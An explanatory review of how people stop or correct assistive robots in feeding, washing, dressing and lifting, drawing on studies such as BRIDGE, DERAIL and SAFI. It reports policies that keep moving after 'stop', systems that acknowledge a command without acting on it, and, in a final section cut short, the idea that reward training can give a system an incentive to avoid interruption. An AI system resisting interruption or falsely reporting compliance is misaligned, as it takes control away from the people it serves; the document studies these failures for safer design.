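*Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot meant to let people eat whole meals by themselves once somebody has set it up and cut the food. The researchers designed it with Tyler Schrenk and, after he died in 2023, with his friend Jonathan Ko. Both men had quadriplegia from spinal cord injuries. Schrenk helped list what can go wrong at a meal, such as the diner coughing, getting drawn into a conversation, pressing the wrong button or no longer wanting the bite. He thought diners could sort out many of these problems themselves if they had enough control.

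Diners control the robot from a web page on their own phone or tablet, which they operate the way they normally do. They can pause the arm whenever it is moving, then resume, try again or send it back. Unless they choose otherwise, the robot waits for their permission before it brings the fork to their mouth and again before it takes the fork away.

Near the face, the arm also stops automatically if it meets a force of more than 1 newton, about the weight of a small apple. A separate program checks 60 times a second that the force sensor and emergency button are connected. The robot stops if it goes half a second without confirmation from this program.

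Five participants and Ko each ate a meal of their choice in a campus office, conference room or cafeteria. Diners solved 47 problems themselves through the web page, and researchers stepped in 24 times. The numbers varied widely between diners. One woman solved two problems and needed help with ten, while one man solved 22, but most of those were unwanted windows that opened on his phone. Twice, a pop-up covered the controls and the robot stopped. This interrupted his lunch, but stopping is the right response when the diner can't see the pause button.

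People pressed the emergency button three times during the six meals. The first time, the arm made a very large, unexpected movement above the plate. A researcher pressed the button and nothing happened, so a colleague shut down the control software. The team blamed the failure on wear in the button's adapter, which the automatic check had evidently not caught, and they did not replace the adapter until after the next meal, Ko's. During that meal, the arm made another large movement, and the robot stopped immediately when Ko pressed the button. The third press was an accident.

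Three presses are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show why someone should test the button before each meal and why the diner needs a second way to stop the robot. After Ko's press and the accidental one, researchers had to restart the software before the meal could continue. Diners who know this may hesitate to press the button, just as some hysteroscopy patients put up with pain because stopping meant a long wait. An ordinary pause doesn't require a restart, so people are more likely to use it early.

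One participant found that the arm could come back right after he sent it away. The robot had brought him a bite but wrongly registered an error. He pressed "back" by mistake, and the arm withdrew. It then returned immediately because he had switched on a setting that let the robot approach whenever its camera found his face. If he had pressed "back" because he wanted no more, the arm would still have returned within a few seconds, despite his refusal. The researchers fixed this before the next participant's meal.

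The same man and Ko both had the most trouble using their usual controls when the fork was closest to them. The first man controlled his phone by voice, which he could not do while he was chewing or while anyone was talking. After each bite, the fork stayed near his mouth until he had finished chewing, which typically took about 30 seconds, and the conversation had paused. His phone also once mistook a number he mentioned in conversation for a command. Ko used a mouth joystick, which he clicked by sucking on a straw. Doing this while chewing risked choking, and he had to move his head around the fork to reach the joystick.

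### Ten meals at home

Ko then used the robot at home for five days, eating two meals a day, some in bed and some in his wheelchair. He fed himself with it at all ten meals. At six of them, the robot delivered at least 80% of the bites without him having to steer it.

Reflections and strong light sometimes caused errors in the face-detection software. He didn't want the fork "nearing my eyes", so he steered the arm himself when this happened. Steering usually took many separate movements, so he found a resting position from which one button press would turn a single joint and bring the fork to his mouth. He decided when each approach began, and the robot no longer had to detect where his face was.

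He also took over when the robot struggled to pick up food. Sometimes he let it move above the plate, then paused it and steered the rest of the way. He said a robot that kept repeating a failed action would frustrate him, but with this one "it is within my control". But the fork still approached at eye level no matter how he adjusted the settings, and he could not work while he ate because he had to watch the robot.

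An occupational therapist judged that the robot moved Ko from depending on others at meals to needing someone on standby. This is good evidence that a person with severe paralysis can correct a robot through an ordinary meal. But Ko had helped design the robot, and a researcher monitored the software every time. The study doesn't show how someone new to the robot would manage alone if the button failed.

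### Choosing and changing the signals in FEAST

The other 2025 system, *FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025), let diners change what their signals meant. The team tested it at home with two of its co-designers, Aimee Whitneck, who has multiple sclerosis, and Benjamin Howe, who has a spinal cord injury and very little head movement. Each ate three meals with it and could signal through a web page, physical buttons, or head and mouth movements.

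By default, the robot brought the food closer when the user opened their mouth. Howe expected to set this off by talking when he had company, so he created a new signal, holding his mouth open for longer. Whitneck kept the original signal because she had to open her mouth very wide to trigger it, so she could talk without setting it off.

Nodding worked less well for her. The robot treated a nod as a signal that she had finished drinking or wiping her mouth. When she leaned forward to drink, her head dipped and the robot moved away too soon, so she switched to a button. Moving away early is annoying, but it is safer than mistaking conversation for a request to put a fork in someone's mouth.

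Diners made these changes through FEAST's language model, which could misunderstand them. Whitneck asked to use the button to finish taking a sip, but the software also applied the change to the fork and the mouth wiper. She discovered this from its summary and needed several more requests to get the arrangement she wanted.

The designers had limited how much harm such a misunderstanding could do. The language model could add only a pause, a wait for a gesture or a retreat from positions the designers had already tested. It could also change existing settings, such as speed, within fixed limits. The emergency stop was a separate button from the one that diners could customise. This seems right, because a person should be able to choose a comfortable signal for "more" without any risk of losing the emergency stop.

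The web page was a less dependable way to stop the robot. Researchers had to help with it eight times over the six meals, seven times because a network fault blocked commands. A stop command sent then could have failed too. Howe also couldn't see his tablet while the wiper was at his mouth, so he couldn't check which gesture the robot was waiting for. He suggested adding a small display to the gripper or letting him ask the robot aloud.

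After a bite, FEAST went to fetch another unless the diner intervened within ten seconds. Whitneck extended this to 100 seconds for a meal with company and still found herself watching the countdown. The robot at least waited for an open mouth before the final approach, so food did not reach the diner's lips just because the countdown ran out. Fixed timing does not work well for many people. When Padmanabha and colleagues tried a fixed interval with 15 people eating alone, only eight found it appropriate.

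Turning the head away is an obvious refusal, but FEAST could miss it. By default, the robot located the diner's head once and moved to a point just outside the mouth, so it would not detect a later turn. For people like Howe who can't lean forward, it used a method from Jenamani, Stabile and colleagues (2024) that places food inside the mouth, and it tracked the head continuously, so it could follow someone who was turning away. FEAST entered a safe mode if the head seemed to leave an expected zone, but the researchers matched that zone to how far the person could normally move, so a deliberate turn would often stay within it.

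### The raised hand and the squeeze ball

Dentists and radiographers have long used simpler signals. A dentist asks the patient to raise a hand for a break, because the patient can't talk during drilling. A patient in the narrow, noisy tube of an MRI scanner holds a rubber bulb that sounds an alarm in the control room when squeezed. Each signal uses a part of the body that the procedure leaves free, and both people know beforehand what it means. A dentist can respond by lifting the drill at once, while a radiographer may speak to the patient first and then have to slide them out.

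Having a signal may help even people who never use it. Around 1970, the American psychologists David Glass and Jerome Singer played bursts of loud noise to volunteers. Some had a switch that would end the noise. The experimenters asked them to use it only if they had to, and most never did. Afterwards, the volunteers with a switch persisted longer with insoluble puzzles and did better at proofreading than those who had heard the same noise without one.

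This result is encouraging, but the study measured how well people coped after the noise, not how distressed they were during it. Noise in a laboratory also differs from a drill or a robot's hand. The study makes it plausible that having a stop signal eases a frightening procedure even when the person never uses it, but it does not show by how much.

The volunteers in the experiment benefited from believing that the switch worked, so a fake one might have comforted them equally well. A care robot with an unreliable button could likewise get good ratings from people who never press it. The robot should therefore have the person try the signal before the wash begins, while nothing is touching her. This shows her that the signal works and lets the robot learn what her raised hand looks like.

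Another option is a soft bulb that she squeezes for as long as she wants the movement to continue. Letting go stops the robot, which protects someone who faints or falls asleep. A weak hand would tire quickly, though, and cause many false stops. During a lift, letting go would have to make the robot take her to the nearest safe place instead.

### What a push means

Pushing the robot's arm away comes naturally and needs no equipment, but an arm under ordinary compliant control does not adjust its later movements in response, so the person has to push again on the next stroke. In 2017, Andrea Bajcsy, Dylan Losey, Anca Dragan and colleagues proposed that a robot should treat a push as evidence that its estimate of what the person wants is wrong.

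In their method, the robot gives every possible path a cost. It measures features of the path, such as how close it comes to a part of the body, and multiplies each by a weight that represents how much the person minds. When she pushes, the robot bends its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push and assumes that she prefers the result. It then updates each weight:

θ_new = θ_old − α(Φ_pushed − Φ_planned)

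Here θ is the weight, Φ is the feature's value along each path, and α sets how much the robot learns from one push. In an invented example, the feature is closeness to a sore elbow, with a value of 0.8 on the planned path and 0.5 on the pushed one. If the weight was 0.2 and α is 1, the new weight is 0.2 − (0.5 − 0.8) = 0.5. The robot now penalizes closeness to the elbow more heavily and stays further away for the rest of the wash. In the researchers' experiments, people spent less time and effort correcting an arm that learned this way than one that only yielded.

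The rule assumes that the person pushed on purpose, to get a better path. If soap stings her eye and she jerks her elbow into the arm, the robot learns a preference she does not have. The error is more serious if she pushes the arm away on purpose because she wants the wash to end. No value of θ means "stop", so however hard she pushes, the update can only change how the robot washes her.

Later work from the same researchers partly addressed this problem. One method updates a single feature per push, since people often change other things about the path by accident. Another estimates whether any known feature explains the push, and learns less when none does. This should make the robot less likely to learn the wrong thing from a flinch. But a push that fits none of the robot's features may also be a refusal, so the robot should not ignore it and carry on.

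Designers sometimes turn off a robot's response to touch. Park and colleagues' robot had touch-sensitive fabric on its arm, and its controller could use contact to alter the arm's movement, but they disabled this response because false readings might have changed the spoon's path.

When a robot is washing someone, it can first respond to either a flinch or a deliberate push by moving off the skin. It can then try to tell which it was, since a flinch is usually brief, while a person who wants the robot's arm gone tends to keep pushing or push again. If the robot still can't tell, it can ask, for example, whether it was too close to the person's elbow or whether they want to stop the wash. It should update its weights only after the person answers.

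### How BRIDGE changes a movement by speech

A person can use speech to tell a robot whether to be gentler or to stop. *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BRIDGE, a system that lets people adjust a robot's movement by talking to it. BRIDGE works on a path planned in advance, whereas a vision-language-action (VLA) model would receive the person's words as a new instruction.

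The planned path is a list of points, each with a position, a speed and a force. The software labels each point with the nearest body part, such as the left wrist. A language model receives these labels, the person's words and the previous exchange, and returns multipliers. "Go slower" halves the speed, and "press harder" doubles the force. Words such as "slightly" or "much" change the amount, up to a factor of about three. For "higher on my arm", the software shifts the path towards the next joint up.

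A change can apply to the whole path or to one area. If someone asks for more force near her wrist, the force at a distance d from the wrist is multiplied by

1 + (k − 1) · exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where k is the requested change and σ is 7 centimetres. If k is 2, the force doubles at the wrist, rises by 61% at 7 centimetres and by 14% at 14 centimetres. This fits the way people talk about their bodies, since "near my wrist" has no sharp edge.

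Each request to press harder doubles the force, so two requests quadruple it. The paper gives a maximum speed of 10 centimetres a second but describes no similar limit on the force that repeated requests can produce, and the robot would need one for washing.

Wang and colleagues tested BRIDGE with 18 residents of an independent living community, aged 74 to 90. Each person did three tasks with a mobile robot. In the first, it scratched near the left wrist, and they had to direct it to stickers on the upper forearm. In the second, it fed them three spoonfuls of apple sauce, slowly so that they would ask it to speed up. In the third, it wiped the left forearm four times with a dry washcloth, and they adjusted the pressure to their liking.

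Participants did each task three times, once with each version of the system, in varying order. With the full system, the robot changed its movement and replied, either confirming the change or asking a question. A second version made the changes silently. A third paused whenever the person spoke and then carried on as before.

With both working versions, people got the robot to the scratching target and made it feed them three to four times as fast. They felt more in control than with the version that changed nothing. The spoken replies didn't significantly improve their sense of control, but they made the robot seem more interactive and its changes easier to recognise. Everyone preferred the version that replied and particularly liked its questions, which followed 17% of their remarks. However, one person expected the constant confirmations to become annoying.

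### The wait before the pause

On average, 1.7 seconds passed between the end of a person's remark and the robot's new movement. The language model took 1.3 seconds of this and the motion planner 0.4. The robot sensibly stood still while it computed the change, but it kept moving until the person had finished speaking.

This makes the wait depend on how much she says. If she says, "Stop, that's the arm I hurt in the garden yesterday", the robot needs only the first word but doesn't receive it until she finishes the sentence. If the sentence takes three seconds, a cloth moving at the maximum speed could travel 30 centimetres in that time, which is longer than most forearms. The 1.7-second average does not include the time she spends speaking.

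A robot washing someone could pause as soon as it hears the person's voice, then decide whether the words concern it. It would pause needlessly when the person chatted to a visitor, but a short pause in a wash does little harm. Jenamani and colleagues interviewed people about feeding robots, and one said that "hitting a switch and then waiting for something to happen" made them feel no longer in control. An immediate pause would at least show the person that the robot had heard them.

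### "Stop", "I'm sore" and "This doesn't feel good"

In their full instructions to the language model, Wang and colleagues allow it to order a stop only if the person explicitly says "stop". It should treat "stop here" as a request about position. Under this rule, the model may not order a stop when the person says only "enough", "get off" or "no more".

A robot washing someone should treat any plausible refusal as a reason to lift the cloth and ask. A single fixed stop word is easy to teach, and it keeps the robot from halting at every vaguely negative remark, which would be tiresome. In the scratching task, for example, "stop here" probably means "scratch this spot". But people in pain don't reliably use the agreed word, and someone with dementia may not remember it. If a woman says "stop here" as the cloth reaches a bruise, she may well want the wash to end. If she doesn't, pausing to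 ask makes the wash a few seconds longer.

The instructions list "I'm sore" alongside "I'm happy today" as examples of irrelevant remarks, which the model should ignore unless they clearly include a request about the movement. For the woman whose forearm is sore, the robot could therefore pause for a second or two and then resume at the same pressure without replying. Soreness is probably the most relevant thing she could mention during physical contact. She may be talking about her back or yesterday's walk, but the robot would find out by asking "Where does it hurt?"

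The robot responds better to "This doesn't feel good." The instructions classify this as unclear, so the robot leaves its path unchanged and asks a short, open question. But the model must not suggest any specific adjustment in the question, including stopping. Wang and colleagues wanted to leave the choice with the user, but this rule may do the opposite for someone in discomfort, because patients often need to hear that stopping is a real option before they will ask for it.

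The paper does not make clear whether the robot, after asking a question, keeps still until the person answers. It describes the robot as generally restarting once the language model has finished. If that also applies when the robot asks a question, the cloth moves again with the same force while the person is still thinking about what to say. This would be harmless if the question was prompted by a misheard word. If it was prompted by "This doesn't feel good", the robot should stay off the person's skin until they reply.

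The experiment is good evidence that older people can correct a robot by speaking, but we can't tell from it how much these rules matter in practice. Participants had instructions to change the position, speed or pressure, and the study did not test whether they could end a task they no longer wanted.

### When people believe a command has worked

One version of the robot ignored every request. In the scratching task, people could see that it had not moved to the stickers, and three quarters of them rated their success at 2 or lower out of 7. Surprisingly, three quarters gave 5 or higher in the washing task, although the robot had not changed its force. The washing ratings did not differ significantly from those for the full system.

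Some participants said they had felt the force change after they asked, which suggests that the high ratings didn't only reflect an original pressure that was already comfortable. Wang and colleagues connect this with research on the illusion of control, in which people believe that their actions caused something they didn't affect. The pause probably contributed to this impression, since the robot stopped when they spoke and then started again, as it would have if it had obeyed. With only 18 people, the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the two versions felt the same, but the results do show that a user's satisfaction is weak evidence that a correction worked.

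Suppose a woman with thin skin asks the robot to use less pressure, but the command fails. She may feel reassured and not ask again, even though the cloth keeps rubbing just as hard. Researchers who rely on questionnaires would record this as a success, so they need to measure the force before and after each request.

Wang and colleagues conclude that robots should tell people what has changed. BRIDGE does this with sentences such as "I'm decreasing the pressure by half", but its language model writes the sentence together with the new settings, before the arm has moved. The sentence therefore describes what the software has ordered, and it could be false if a later fault stops the arm from carrying out the order. Confirming the change only after the robot's force sensor has registered a lighter touch would be safer.

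### Noticing a mistake in time

A person has to notice that something is going wrong before she can stop it. *Mirror Eyes* (2025) describes an experiment in which 33 people told a robot to pick up objects and put them elsewhere, watched it work and interrupted it when it made a mistake. The robot had eyes on a screen, and in one condition each eye showed a mirror-like image of whatever the robot was attending to. People detected mistakes earlier with these eyes than with plain ones, although nobody had explained the images to them.

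The robot was not touching anyone, and a person in a chair could easily see it choose the wrong object. In personal care, however, the first sign of a mistake may be the touch itself. Someone having her back washed can't see the robot's eyes or hand, so the equivalent for her would be a few words before each new contact, such as "left shoulder next", followed by a long enough pause for her to say no.

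## Stopping an action that is partly done

When a person says no, the robot has to stop moving and leave her in a safe position. It might keep washing her, or it might halt instantly and leave her leg in the air. Researchers now have good tests of whether a robot stops, mostly with objects in simulation. There is much less evidence about whether stopping leaves a person in a safe position, so answering that question requires working through particular cases.

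### Why a robot may carry on

A robot that can follow "wash my arm" may not be able to follow "stop", because a vision-language-action model (VLA) learns mostly from recordings in which an instruction comes with a movement. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) tested three trained policies with empty, neutral or nonsense instructions. The arm never stayed still, though the instruction affected which task it began. Given proper instructions, the same policies completed 92.5% to 96% of their tasks.

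*DERAIL* (2026) tested what happens when the instruction changes partway through a task. In one simulated scene, a robot arm began one of ten tasks, such as putting a bowl on a cabinet, and then received an instruction to do another, such as turning on a stove. The researchers discarded any movements left over from the current action chunk, so leftover movements could not explain a failure. π0.5, the successor to π0, completed the new task in 90% of runs when the change came after 10 steps, but in only 34% when it came after 25. In another scene, with coloured blocks and a button, π0.5's success rate fell from 23% to 6% to under 1% as the change came later.

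Sometimes the robot completed a different task from the one it had just been given. In the block scene, π0 did this in 31% of the runs where the task was changed latest. This is a problem in personal care, because people often object only once the cloth has reached the sore place.

### Visual habit

*DERAIL* attributes these failures largely to the training recordings, in which a gripper close to a bowl almost always goes on to grasp it. The policy therefore tends to continue whatever action the camera images suggest, and a new instruction may do little to change that.

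To test this, the researchers replaced every instruction with "remain still" and counted how often five policies completed the original task anyway. Four of them did so in 46% to 60% of runs on average, and π0 in 19%. When the researchers kept the instruction but replaced the camera images with a blank colour, no policy completed the task in more than 2% of runs. The task was obvious from some scenes, which probably raised the "remain still" figures. Where all ten tasks shared one scene, the policies completed the original task in only 2% to 13% of those runs. Even when the arm didn't complete the original task, it often carried out another one instead of staying still.

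A smaller experiment shows that what matters in the image is how close the gripper appears to its target. OpenVLA-OFT, another VLA, was partway to a bowl when its instruction changed to "remain still". It lifted the bowl in all 20 runs. When the researchers hid everything except the robot and the bowl, it still lifted the bowl in 17. When they froze the images at the starting view, so that the gripper no longer appeared near the bowl, it never lifted the bowl.

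The researchers also held the images constant and compared π0.5's internal activity under four instructions as its gripper approached a bottle. In the language part of the network, the differences in activity were almost as large near the bottle as earlier in the movement. In the action expert, which generates the motion, they shrank to less than a fifth of their earlier size. The new instruction was still present in the network but barely affected the arm. This tracing covered only a few moments, but it suggests that a robot could reply "Okay, stopping" and keep moving.

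Software agents make a similar mistake. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduced InterruptBench, which tests language models on 165 web tasks in which the user adds, corrects or drops a detail partway. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the six models tested, completed about 55% of tasks after an addition. In one failed run, the user asked for walking and driving times and then specified a starting point. The agent might acknowledge such a change, but it left the old starting point in the form and gave times for the wrong journey. Newer models are much stronger and probably do better, and the benchmark doesn't test a plain order to stop. Still, the example shows that an acknowledgement is poor evidence that a software agent has changed its behaviour.

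### Training on "remain still"

An obvious remedy is to teach the policy what "remain still" means. *DERAIL* trained OpenVLA-OFT on 100 short examples in which the instruction was "remain still" and the arm did not move, along with 50 ordinary demonstrations. It then started each of the ten tasks and changed the instruction to "remain still" after 5 to 25 steps.

The arm usually kept going. Over the next 100 steps, or about five seconds, the gripper travelled 41 centimetres on average and finished 23 centimetres from where it started, roughly the distance from wrist to elbow. In all 50 runs it finished more than 10 centimetres away.

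This doesn't prove that training can't work, because the added training had no examples of stopping while the gripper held something, which is when a person would most need the robot to stop. In every "remain still" example, the gripper was open and the arm was not in the middle of a task.

### Steering away from the old task

*DERAIL* also proposes a correction that needs no retraining, called counterfactual action steering. At each step, the software asks the policy for a movement under the new instruction. It then asks what the policy would do with the same images under the old one. The difference between the two is the effect of the new instruction, and the method exaggerates it:

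a = a_new + w(a_new − a_old)

Here a_new and a_old are the two movements and w is the strength of the correction. The full method steers away from every task whose recorded paths pass near the gripper, with a larger w for closer paths. It leaves the command to open or close the gripper unchanged.

Suppose the instruction changes from a red block to a blue one. The policy would move the arm 4 millimetres towards the red block and 2 towards the blue under the new instruction, compared with 5 towards the red and none towards the blue under the old one. If w is 0.6, the corrected movement is 4 + 0.6 × (4 − 5) = 3.4 millimetres towards the red block and 2 + 0.6 × (2 − 0) = 3.2 towards the blue. Repeating this correction over many steps can pull the arm away from the red block.

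The method raised π0.5's success in the block scene from 5.8% to 54.6% for changes midway through the task, but only from 0.8% to 14.2% for the latest changes. On a physical arm switching between two blocks, steering raised π0's successes from 22 to 52 out of 80 attempts, but the arm still failed in about a third of attempts.

The researchers tested steering on switching to another task, and the formula looks badly suited to stopping. If the policy correctly produces no movement for "stop", a_new is 0 and the result is −0.6 × a_old, so the arm moves backwards. If the word has little effect on the policy and a_new is 90% of a_old, steering reduces the movement only to 84% of a_old. A person who wants the washing to end needs a more dependable way to stop the arm.

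### SAFI and the takeover test

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, studied how to prevent a policy from carrying out a particular task. They also noticed that when a policy refuses to start, the usual tests don't show what it would do partway through the task.

In their takeover test, the original policy begins the forbidden task, and then the retrained policy takes control. An early takeover comes ten steps after the gripper starts to close. A mid-task takeover comes halfway between that point and the end of the task.

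One policy had learned to refuse by returning the arm to its home position. It never turned on a stove when it controlled the arm from the start. When it took over early in the task, it turned on the stove in 97.5% of runs, and when it took over mid-task, it did so every time. With a wine bottle, the same policy never completed the task after taking over mid-task, but something fell in 65% of runs. Other policies also dropped the bottle instead of putting it on its rack. A test that counted only completed tasks would score a dropped bottle as a successful refusal.

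Some retraining methods prevented completion by making the arm move wildly. One trained the policy to move away from the demonstrated actions, which cut completion to about 12%. But the policy's commands reached the controller's limits in every run, and in two of the three groups of tasks the held object ended up an average of 64 centimetres from where it had been. A robot that stopped washing someone in this way while holding their wrist could do more harm than if it had continued.

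The researchers' own method, State-Aware Fallback Imitation (SAFI), teaches the policy what to do instead. They take recordings of the forbidden task, keep the images and the instruction, and replace every action with a hold, in which the arm stays still and the gripper stays as it is. The policy learns these holds along with the original actions for other tasks, by minimising

L = E_forbidden[ℓ(Â, A_hold)] + E_other[ℓ(Â, A)]

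where Â is the predicted action chunk, A_hold the hold, A the recorded chunk and ℓ the average absolute difference between two chunks. The first term penalises movement during the forbidden task, and the other preserves the rest of the robot's abilities. Without that second term, the robot could no longer do any of its other tasks.

After takeover, the original policy completed the forbidden tasks in 99.7% of runs and the SAFI policy in 1.3%. The main exception was a forbidden task with a bowl between a plate and a small dish, which the SAFI policy still completed in 27.5% of mid-task runs. This rose to 37.5% when those runs lasted twice as long, so a policy that seems to have stopped may still finish the task later. Nothing fell in the SAFI runs, and held objects ended up about 3 centimetres from where they had been. The SAFI policy still completed 93% to 97% of its permitted tasks.

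The most useful result for personal care is that whether the policy stopped mid-task depended on which part of the task its training examples covered. When the hold examples covered only the part before the gripper closed, the policy refused to start but completed 99% to 100% of tasks after takeover. When the same number of examples were spread over the whole task, it completed 0.6%. A developer who wants a robot to stop partway through dressing someone therefore needs examples that begin with the arm already in the sleeve.

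SAFI may have succeeded where the "remain still" training failed partly because its examples covered the middle of the task. Its task was also easier. SAFI trains in a fixed prohibition, so the same images and instruction always call for a hold. A washing robot has to wash a woman's arm and then stop when she says "stop", even though its view has hardly changed. Liu and colleagues did not test a spoken stop.

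They ran all their tests in simulation, with objects such as bowls and bottles, and used only tasks in which a scripted hold had already proved safe. They say that when contact is already under way, a controlled movement may be needed instead of a hold. Most personal care involves this kind of contact.

### Putting the stop outside the policy

Designers can let another part of the system interrupt the policy instead of teaching the policy to stop. The visual habit then matters much less, because the policy no longer controls whether the arm moves.

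*VITA-E* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) ran two copies of a model on a humanoid robot. One controls the current task while the other listens. When a user asks the robot to stop, the listening copy produces a halt marker, which ends the first copy's control loop and sends a stop command to the robot. The robot stopped in all 30 emergency-stop trials and switched tasks correctly in 28 of 30 task-switching trials. In the two failed switches, the model replied in words but did not change the task.

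The system still depends on a language model to recognise the request. The model's rate of correct responses to stop requests rose from 0% to 100% after special training, but that rate doesn't measure how far the arm moved before it stopped. Spoken replies took 2.26 seconds on average. A stop could be quicker because the halt marker comes at the start of the model's output, but even one second is a long time if a cloth is rubbing broken skin.

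*HODAgent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid robot whose high-level software listens and plans while a separate controller moves the body. Stop commands can interrupt the controller directly. The robot halted and returned to a stable stand in 9 of 10 trials, but handled a spoken correction during movement in only 6 of 10.

Delays can still occur with this design. In one of their examples, a user told the robot to find a man in black and wave to him. As it approached, the man said, "Stop approaching me!" While the software was still processing his words, the planner sent another command to move forward 30 centimetres, and the robot began that movement 1.46 seconds after his request. It then stopped and abandoned the task. The robot was right to obey the man even though someone else had given the instruction, but the planner should not have sent any new movements until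 the software had processed his words.

A simpler design stops the robot with a single spoken word. *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025) describes a speech program that stops a robot arm when it hears "STOP" and keeps it stopped until the user says "OKAY". It detected both words in every trial with three participants. Keeping the robot stopped is a good idea because it prevents the action from resuming when the policy produces another chunk. But "okay" is a poor restart word for personal care, because a carer might say it to comfort someone and the robot would start again.

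The evidence for reliable stopping is stronger for these designs than for retraining, although the trials were small and none involved personal care. The person's signal should go to a separate program that can block the policy's movements. Training such as SAFI's may still be useful as a backup. The separate program must also track what the robot is holding, because a command that only halts the arm could leave someone in danger.

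### What a stop does to the motors

The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three stop categories. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately, so how the machine comes to rest depends on its momentum, gravity and brakes. In a category 1 stop, the motors bring the machine to a controlled halt and then lose power. A category 2 stop is also a controlled halt, but the motors keep their power and can hold a position or move again. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1.

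Cutting power immediately is dependable because it works even if the control software has failed. It suits a robot alone in a cage, but it can hurt someone the robot is touching. An arm without brakes may sag onto the person below it. If the brakes lock when the power goes off, the arm stays up but becomes rigid, so a man whose hand it has pinned against a bed rail can't push it away. Some grippers keep their hold without power and others lose it. A robot balancing on two legs will probably fall.

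An ordinary request to stop washing or dressing usually calls for a category 2 stop, because the motors need power to lower a leg or take a spoon out of a mouth. The person also needs an emergency stop in case the robot malfunctions, as when the feeding arm made a large unexpected movement during Jonathan Ko's meal. Even then, a controlled halt is usually safer if the controller still works.

After the initial halt, the robot can stay still, let go, reduce its force, go back the way it came, or finish the smallest step that leaves the person safe. Simple mechanics and ordinary care practice are enough to make most of these choices, though trials with people could change the details.

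### A spoon in the mouth

A diner shakes her head slightly when the spoon is already between her lips. If the robot freezes, she can't explain what is wrong, and she could knock her teeth on the spoon if she coughs. If the gripper opens, the handle drops and the spoon may tip up against the roof of her mouth. If she can't use her hands, she can't take it out. If the robot finishes the bite, it gives her food that she may have just refused.

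The best response is to reduce the arm's stiffness immediately so the spoon can move with her head, and then draw the spoon straight out. VITA-E's method of reversing its recent movements would suit this case fairly well, since the spoon just came in that way. The robot needs to retreat only far enough for her to close her mouth and speak.

Stopping is harder when the person being fed has bitten down on the spoon, because pulling could hurt their teeth. The arm should stay loose and wait until the spoon slides freely. If it doesn't come free within a few seconds, the robot should call someone.

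### An arm in a sleeve

A robot is helping a man put on a shirt, and he asks it to stop when the sleeve has reached his elbow. If the robot freezes, the shirt will keep him attached to it. Taking the sleeve off means dragging it back over his elbow and hand, where it could catch his thumb, and he may not want it off if he only wants a rest. Pulling the sleeve up to his shoulder would take only a few seconds, but it would complete the action he asked the robot to stop.

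Here the robot should slacken the fabric so that the sleeve doesn't snap back, then let go and move away. This leaves him half dressed, which is uncomfortable but safe, and he can decide what happens next.

In two situations, the robot should do something else first. If its other hand is supporting a weak arm, it must lower the arm onto his lap or the bed. If a jumper is covering his face, it should uncover his face by the shorter route, even if that means pulling the jumper on. The robot can't leave him unable to see, and thick fabric could make it hard for him to breathe.

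### A soapy limb held up

A robot holds up a woman's forearm with one hand and washes the underside with the other. When she says stop, the washing hand should leave her skin immediately. The supporting hand can't do the same, because a weak arm would drop and might hit the bed rail.

Even loosening the supporting hand is risky, because soap makes skin slippery. If the robot pinches the arm between two fingers, friction holds it up only while

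2μN ≥ W

where W is the weight the hand supports, N the force from each finger and μ the coefficient of friction, a measure of how well the surfaces grip. Suppose W is 15 newtons. If μ is 0.5 on dry skin, each finger has to press with 15 newtons. If soap reduces μ to 0.1, each has to press with 75, which is above the 70-newton comfort limit worked out earlier for the forearm under PrioriTouch's formula. These friction values are illustrative, but they show why a robot should support a wet limb from underneath. A pinching hand might have to choose between hurting her and dropping her arm.

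The robot can freeze for a moment, but her shoulder will tire and she may be unable to lower the arm herself. The smallest safe step is therefore to lower her arm slowly onto a towel and then let go. The soap may itch, so the robot should offer to rinse it off. Rinsing is more washing, so she can refuse it. If she does, the robot should give her a towel if she can use one and tell a carer that there is soap on her skin.

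### A person lifted off the bed

If a robot let go of a person during a lift, she would fall. It cannot really ease its force either, because the total upward force on a person held still must equal her weight, which is about 590 newtons for a 60-kilogram woman. The robot can spread this force over a larger area of her back and thighs, but if it pushes up with less, she starts to drop.

A robot that is lifting a person can safely freeze for longer than one that is feeding her with a spoon, provided its motors and brakes can hold her. Freezing gives the robot a moment to check its surroundings. But the pressure on her thighs and ribs continues, and she may become frightened and struggle, making a fall more likely. The position is therefore not safe enough to hold through a full conversation about what she wants.

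The robot has to lower her onto something. If she has only just left the mattress, it should lower her back onto the bed. If she is already above the wheelchair seat, it should sit her down, because carrying her back would prolong a lift she has asked to end. In between, it should compare the time and danger of each route. The nearer surface may be less safe, for example because a carer has started changing the sheets or the chair's brakes are off. If she asked to go back to bed but the chair is much safer, the robot should tell her, "I'm putting you down in the chair first," and then ask whether she still wants to return. This fits the legal allowance for reaching a safe stopping point, which doesn't cover the rest of the transfer.

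The size of that last step matters. *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigation test in which an agent must complete its current basic task before it switches to a more urgent one. This rule is reasonable for fetching a book, but if a designer treated "move her to the wheelchair" as one basic task, a robot following it would finish every transfer, however early the person objected.

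Reversing stored movements is riskier when the robot is holding a person than when it is holding a spoon. The person may have slipped a few centimetres or put an arm out, so the path that lifted them safely may not lower them safely. The robot has to sense their position and weight all the way down, which AIREC's replayed lift could not do. If the power fails, the brakes need to hold the person, and a carer needs a way to lower them by hand, as many patient hoists allow.

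## Whether a system has reason to accept being interrupted

A vision-language-action model may carry on after "stop" out of habit, but a robot can also carry on because its training has discouraged stopping. In reinforcement learning, software tries out actions, receives a number called a reward, and gradually shifts towards whatever earned more. If a robot is rewarded only for finished washes, each stop reduces its reward, and training will tend to reinforce any behaviour that makes stops rarer. Researchers say that such a robot has an incentive, or a reason, to avoid interruption. They mean only that avoiding interruption earns more reward, whether or not the robot fears being switched off.

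### How a robot could learn to avoid being stopped

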